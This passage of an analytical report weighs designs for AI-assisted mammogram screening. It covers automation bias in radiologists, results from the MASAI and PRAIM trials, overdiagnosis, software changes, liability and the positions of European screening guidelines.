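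| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, though even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment did not include readings without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns may be larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Some of the suggestions were also too high, so choosing the wrong category did not always mean missing a cancer.

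A newer experiment does include unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using AI.

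False alarms had no such effect. When the AI marked something harmless, readers were right more often than they had been alone (39% against 21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' conclusion that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Less experienced readers may not dismiss them, however. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of brain scan readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that suggestions that were too high misled inexperienced radiologists most easily.

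We can use the British figures to estimate what happens under each design to a cancer that the AI misses. If two readers overlook cancers independently, the chance that both miss a given cancer is the square of the chance that one does.

| Design | Chance that a cancer missed by the AI goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 0.29² ≈ 8% |
| Marking | 0.61² ≈ 37% |
| Sorting or replacement | 61% |
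| Clearing | 100% |

The figures for cancers missed by two readers are too low, because colleagues tend to overlook the same difficult ones. The experiment was also small, and the researchers chose the images so that the AI would miss 14 of the 40 cancers. Still, losses after a failure grow with the degree of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Whether the design finds fewer cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI misses, and *d* the resulting fall in readers' sensitivity for those cancers. To make up for it, the AI has to raise their sensitivity for the other cancers by at least

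*g* = *m* × *d* / (1 − *m*).

In an American study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), an AI system missed about 26% of cancers at a strict threshold and 6% at a lenient one. With *d* at 32 percentage points, the AI would need to add 11 points at the strict threshold and 2 at the lenient one. But at the lenient threshold it flagged 42% of all women, and so many flags would slow the readers down. The British readers took a median of 34 seconds over images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over images with none.

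MASAI's interval cancers reflect both effects combined, since a cancer that the AI and the reader both miss will usually be found later. There were about 82 in the sorting group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a serious loss. The researchers had decided in advance that sorting would be acceptable if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% higher than the other group's. Sorting met that standard, because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher.

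That 20% margin is the tolerable loss *D* from the earlier sections. It amounts to about one more interval cancer per 2,800 women. With a 15% margin, the same data would have failed the test. Someone who accepts the 20% margin can set the upper bound at sorting or above, which the reader experiments alone would not have justified.

The result applies to readers who were fairly new to the AI. Eisemann and colleagues note that radiologists in PRAIM were also still learning to use it, and that their behaviour might change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found such a change across more than 100,000 scans in an American hospital system. Radiologists there at first rejected 30% of the AI's findings of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking,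 and the rejection rate doesn't show which. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopists is another reason to repeat the measurement after some years, including readings without AI.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

If radiologists use AI advice badly, the AI can instead decide some cases alone and radiologists can decide the rest without it. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues argued for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), after an experiment in which they varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and the patient's history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded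 that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to both.

Their radiologists relied on the AI too little, while those in Dratsch and colleagues' study relied on it too much. The two findings are compatible, because a person can discount good advice on one case and accept bad advice on another. Dividing the work between the radiologist and the AI avoids the problem of combining their opinions either way. Division may still not be best for mammograms. MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's marks and found more cancers than unaided pairs did, but nobody compared this approach with dividing the cases.

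Clearing is the form of division that programmes are most likely to consider. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

The calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found at the time. Of 2,881 cancers in the whole study, 45 (1.6%) were in mammograms tagged as normal, but neither the AI nor the readers would have known of any others until later. The American study followed women for a year through a cancer registry. At the lenient threshold, its AI would have cleared a similar share of mammograms, 58%, and these contained 6% of the cancers. The systems and populations differ, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with follow-up. Even so, 1.6% is probably too low. (Radiologists in the American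 study missed 11% of cancers, so 6% is not necessarily a bad result.)

PRAIM also provides weak evidence that the normal tag made readers less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. But the difference is based on only 45 cancers and is borderline statistically significant. It could also have arisen because radiologists switched to their old software when a tagged mammogram looked suspicious. In an eye-tracking study that DOTmed describes, low AI scores likewise seemed to reassure radiologists, who moved through those mammograms faster.

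Less is known about how well readers would read the remaining mammograms after the AI clears some. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a higher share of cancers could make readers more alert. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard visual search researcher, who doubts that the change would be large. If 0.4% of women have cancer and the AI clears half of the mammograms, the share among the rest rises only to 0.8%. He added that readers might behave as if it had risen much more, which only testing them could show.

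A recalculation cannot settle these questions, because the radiologists in PRAIM did read the tagged mammograms. The Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Spain that went further, comparing partly automated triage with double reading for 31,301 women on workload, detection and recalls. A programme that wanted to clear mammograms should start from this kind of evidence and also measure interval cancers.

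### Missed cancers, false recalls and overdiagnosis

The expected-loss formula requires a judgment of how bad a missed cancer is relative to a false recall. In MASAI, sorting found more cancers than double reading and caused practically no more false recalls, so sorting is the better choice whatever that judgment is.

When deciding whether AI should clear mammograms, the reading time and recalls needed to find each cancer do matter. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal. If both readers took the measured average of 39 seconds per mammogram, finding each cancer took about 170 hours of reading. For each cancer found, there were also about 94 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer. At the control group's detection rate, the figures would be about 90 hours and 45 such recalls. Programmes might reasonably disagree about whether that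 is a good use of scarce radiologists.

Another risk is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The UK National Screening Committee warned in its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) that AI could increase overdiagnosis and so cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety. In PRAIM, more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done so. The MASAI results were more favourable, as 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of in situ cancers did not increase.

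However, the 76 additional cancers came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Double reading may have caught the others at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed a year or two earlier, or they may be overdiagnosed. The same doubt applies to MASAI's higher sensitivity (80.5% against 73.8%), because every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. Results from the next screening round would help distinguish the two explanations, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

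### Scanners, software and responsibility

An AI system can also fail across a whole site at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found more cancers than the first reader on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect any decisions, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones. If a programme that lets AI clear mammograms overlooked such a shift, nobody would see the cancers that the AI missed. With sorting, at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, although a low score might falsely reassure her.

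Evidence on errors comes from a narrow range of equipment. The studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* used scanners from only two makers and mammograms from five European countries and the United States, taken no later than 2018. The software also changes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a newer one to 93.5%. MASAI sent mammograms with the highest score to two readers and all others to one, so under its rule an update of this size would halve the share of such cancers that depend on a single reader. Another update could increase that share. PRAIM's software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. A programme therefore has to repeat at least part of the test after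 each change.

Radiologists in PRAIM avoided the AI software for suspicious mammograms, where the safety net might have helped, partly because it was poorly linked to existing image systems. Their marks did not display properly in colleagues' software, which made joint discussions awkward. For part of the study, the AI software also could not enlarge all four images of a woman at once.

The integration budget may be hard to recover from savings in reading time alone. In MASAI, sorting saved 48,444 readings for 53,000 women. At about 50 seconds per reading, the average in PRAIM's AI group, that is about 680 hours, or less than half of a radiologist's working year, though MASAI's Swedish readers may be slower or faster. The time saved is most valuable where there are no radiologists to hire, while better detection is the stronger argument elsewhere.

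Liability is unresolved. Eisemann and colleagues say that before AI replaces human double reading, guidelines should define when it may do so, and that the assessment should cover the legal implications. While a radiologist reads every mammogram, a hospital can point to the person who made the decision. If software clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them, the hospital and the manufacturer would have to agree in advance who is liable for a missed cancer. Marking could create a smaller legal problem. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and if a rejected alert later proves to have pointed to a cancer, there may be a record that the software flagged it.

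### What screening authorities recommend

The European guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and suggest that programmes not use single reading with AI support. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. According to the European Commission's *Working groups*, the guideline panel decided on AI in July 2023, well before MASAI's results on interval cancers. The guidelines have no separate recommendation on sorting, but their advice against single reading is hard to reconcile with a design in which one radiologist reads most mammograms.

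New guidelines from Italian specialist societies go further. They suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need one reader and which need two, partly because of a chronic shortage of radiologists, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. They advise against replacing the second reader with AI. The guidelines are not binding, AuntMinnieEurope notes.

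The European Society of Breast Imaging is more cautious and recommends treating AI as an optional aid whose findings radiologists may always overrule (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026, in *ESR Essentials*). In the United Kingdom, the National Screening Committee advises on major changes to screening, and the EDITH trial will test AI on 700,000 women at 30 sites (ESMO Daily Reporter, *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*). Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark are ahead of much of this advice and already use AI, largely because they lack staff (ScienceBlog, *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*).

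### The range for mammogram reading

If a service has enough radiologists for double reading, the acceptable range runs from double reading through marking to sorting. If it does not, sorting is the only one of the five designs in the range. For a service that can choose among the three, the secondary criteria favour sorting if the AI works with its scanners and image software, because sorting has the best evidence on cancers and frees some of the radiologists' time. If the AI does not work well with those systems, the service could reasonably keep double reading until it does.

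The lower limit depends mainly on measurement. MASAI counted the readings each design takes, and a service can count its own readers. Accepting the detection rate of ordinary double reading as good enough is a judgement. A programme that required 6 cancers per 1,000 women in a population like MASAI's would have to rule out double reading and start at marking or sorting.

The upper limit rests partly on measurement. A randomised trial showed that sorting keeps interval cancers within a 20% margin, although people chose that margin. Setting the limit at sorting is a judgement, because no comparable result shows that replacement or clearing does harm. For replacement, Eisemann and colleagues cite the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. But the study compared both methods on the same mammograms,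 so it provides little evidence about how carefully a radiologist reads when AI is the only other reader. A trial that randomly assigned women to replacement or sorting, and followed them until the next screening, could justify raising the limit.
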